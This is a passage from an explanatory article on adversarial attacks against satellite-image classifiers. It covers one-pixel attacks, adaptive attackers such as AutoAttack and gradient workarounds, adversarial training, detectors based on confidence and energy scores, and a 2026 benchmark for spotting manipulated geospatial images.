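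Verification could also screen incoming images. If an attacker has flipped a label by changing one pixel, changing that pixel back restores the original label, so the altered image fails a check for one-pixel robustness. The screen would catch every successful one-pixel attack, but it would also flag unaltered images whose label can be flipped by changing one pixel. For the networks that Su and colleagues tested on the original CIFAR-10, that is at least 23% to 35% of the correctly classified photographs.

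Practical satellite work still lacks guarantees of this kind, and *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* lists certified defences among the advances the field needs.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence needs testing against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. Many published defences looked strong only because their inventors tested them with attacks that the defences happened to disrupt. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that when Croce and Hein tested 49 defences for photographs with AutoAttack in 2020, accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 defences and more than 30 points lower for eight.

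AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size; FAB, which looks for a nearby decision boundary; and Square Attack, which searches at random using only the network's scores. It doesn't adapt to a particular defence, so an attacker who knows the defence may do better.

JPEG compression and total variation minimisation failed a test of this kind. Their rounding and random steps make gradients useless or misleading, which stops a simple white-box attack. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this by running the defence normally to compute the network's output, but treating it as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. They reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs to 0%. The low attack success rates after compression and smoothing in the fog experiments may therefore be weak evidence of how well those steps would work against an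 attacker who expects them.

RSAT is a form of adversarial training for optical and radar remote-sensing images. It first trains the network on unaltered images, then lowers the loss on altered and unaltered ones together. Zhang and colleagues applied it to hyperspectral images, using an attack that wasn't tailored to the defence. On the Houston scene, its accuracy was 95.84% without an attack and 3.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 27.52% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training. This doesn't show that RSAT fails on the optical and radar images it was made for. Something may also have gone wrong in the training, since the first step alone gave only 41.33% accuracy without an attack.

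The one-pixel search can adapt to median filters and restoration programs, as it can to resizing, so these defenses also need to be tested against a search that adapts to them. A fair test would report how often the search succeeds and how many queries it takes.

### Detecting altered images

A detector tries to recognise altered images without changing the classifier. Xu, Bai and colleagues describe two detection methods for satellite scenes. One works per class, because classifiers tend to assign adversarial examples to a few classes. It compares the confidence scores of original and altered images and sets a separate threshold for each class, so a tile labelled "beach" might need more confidence to pass as unaltered than one labelled "harbour".

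The other uses a difference in energy, which is usually defined as −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)) for class scores z₁ to zₖ. In the earlier river example, the original scores of 4, 2 and 0 give an energy of −4.14, and the attacked scores of 2.8, 3.2 and 0 give −3.74. Energy contains information that confidence lacks, because adding the same amount to every score changes the energy but not the probabilities. An attacker who knows the method can add the energy to the attack's loss and search for an image that gets a wrong label and a normal energy. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods for photographs and digits with attacks that took the detector into account.

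The broadest recent test on satellite images comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation that advises the government. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) trained 20 network architectures to recognise three kinds of manipulation: images altered by generative AI, pixel-level perturbations and adversarial patches. The networks included ordinary image classifiers, networks pretrained on Earth observation data, and models that combine images with text. The detector had to identify the kind of manipulation because an analyst would follow up a fabricated building differently from a perturbed file.

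The networks most often confused authentic images with those containing subtle pixel-level perturbations. They could usually separate generated content and patches when the test images resembled the training images. Similarly, a blog post by IQT, an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, found that patches in overhead images may fool an object detector but are easy to uncover. A patch has to be strong enough to dominate part of the scene, while a change of a few levels can be as small as ordinary sensor noise. A detector that compares neighbouring pixels might find a lone bright pixel more easily than a faint dense perturbation because the change is strong and local, but it would have the same trouble with small real objects as a median filter.

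Performance weakened on manipulation variants that were absent from training and on images from outside sources. Zaveri and Maiya therefore warn that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee reliable screening in practice. Attackers can choose a method that wasn't in the detector's training data, so the results on new variants are closer to what users should expect.

Their benchmark also contains equal numbers of images in each class, which allows fair comparisons between networks but doesn't match the mix of images found in practice. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags 5% of authentic ones. If half the images are altered, 95% of its alerts are correct. If only 10 in 10,000 are altered, it raises about 509 alerts, of which fewer than 10 are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct in that case, it could wrongly flag only about one authentic image in 1,000.
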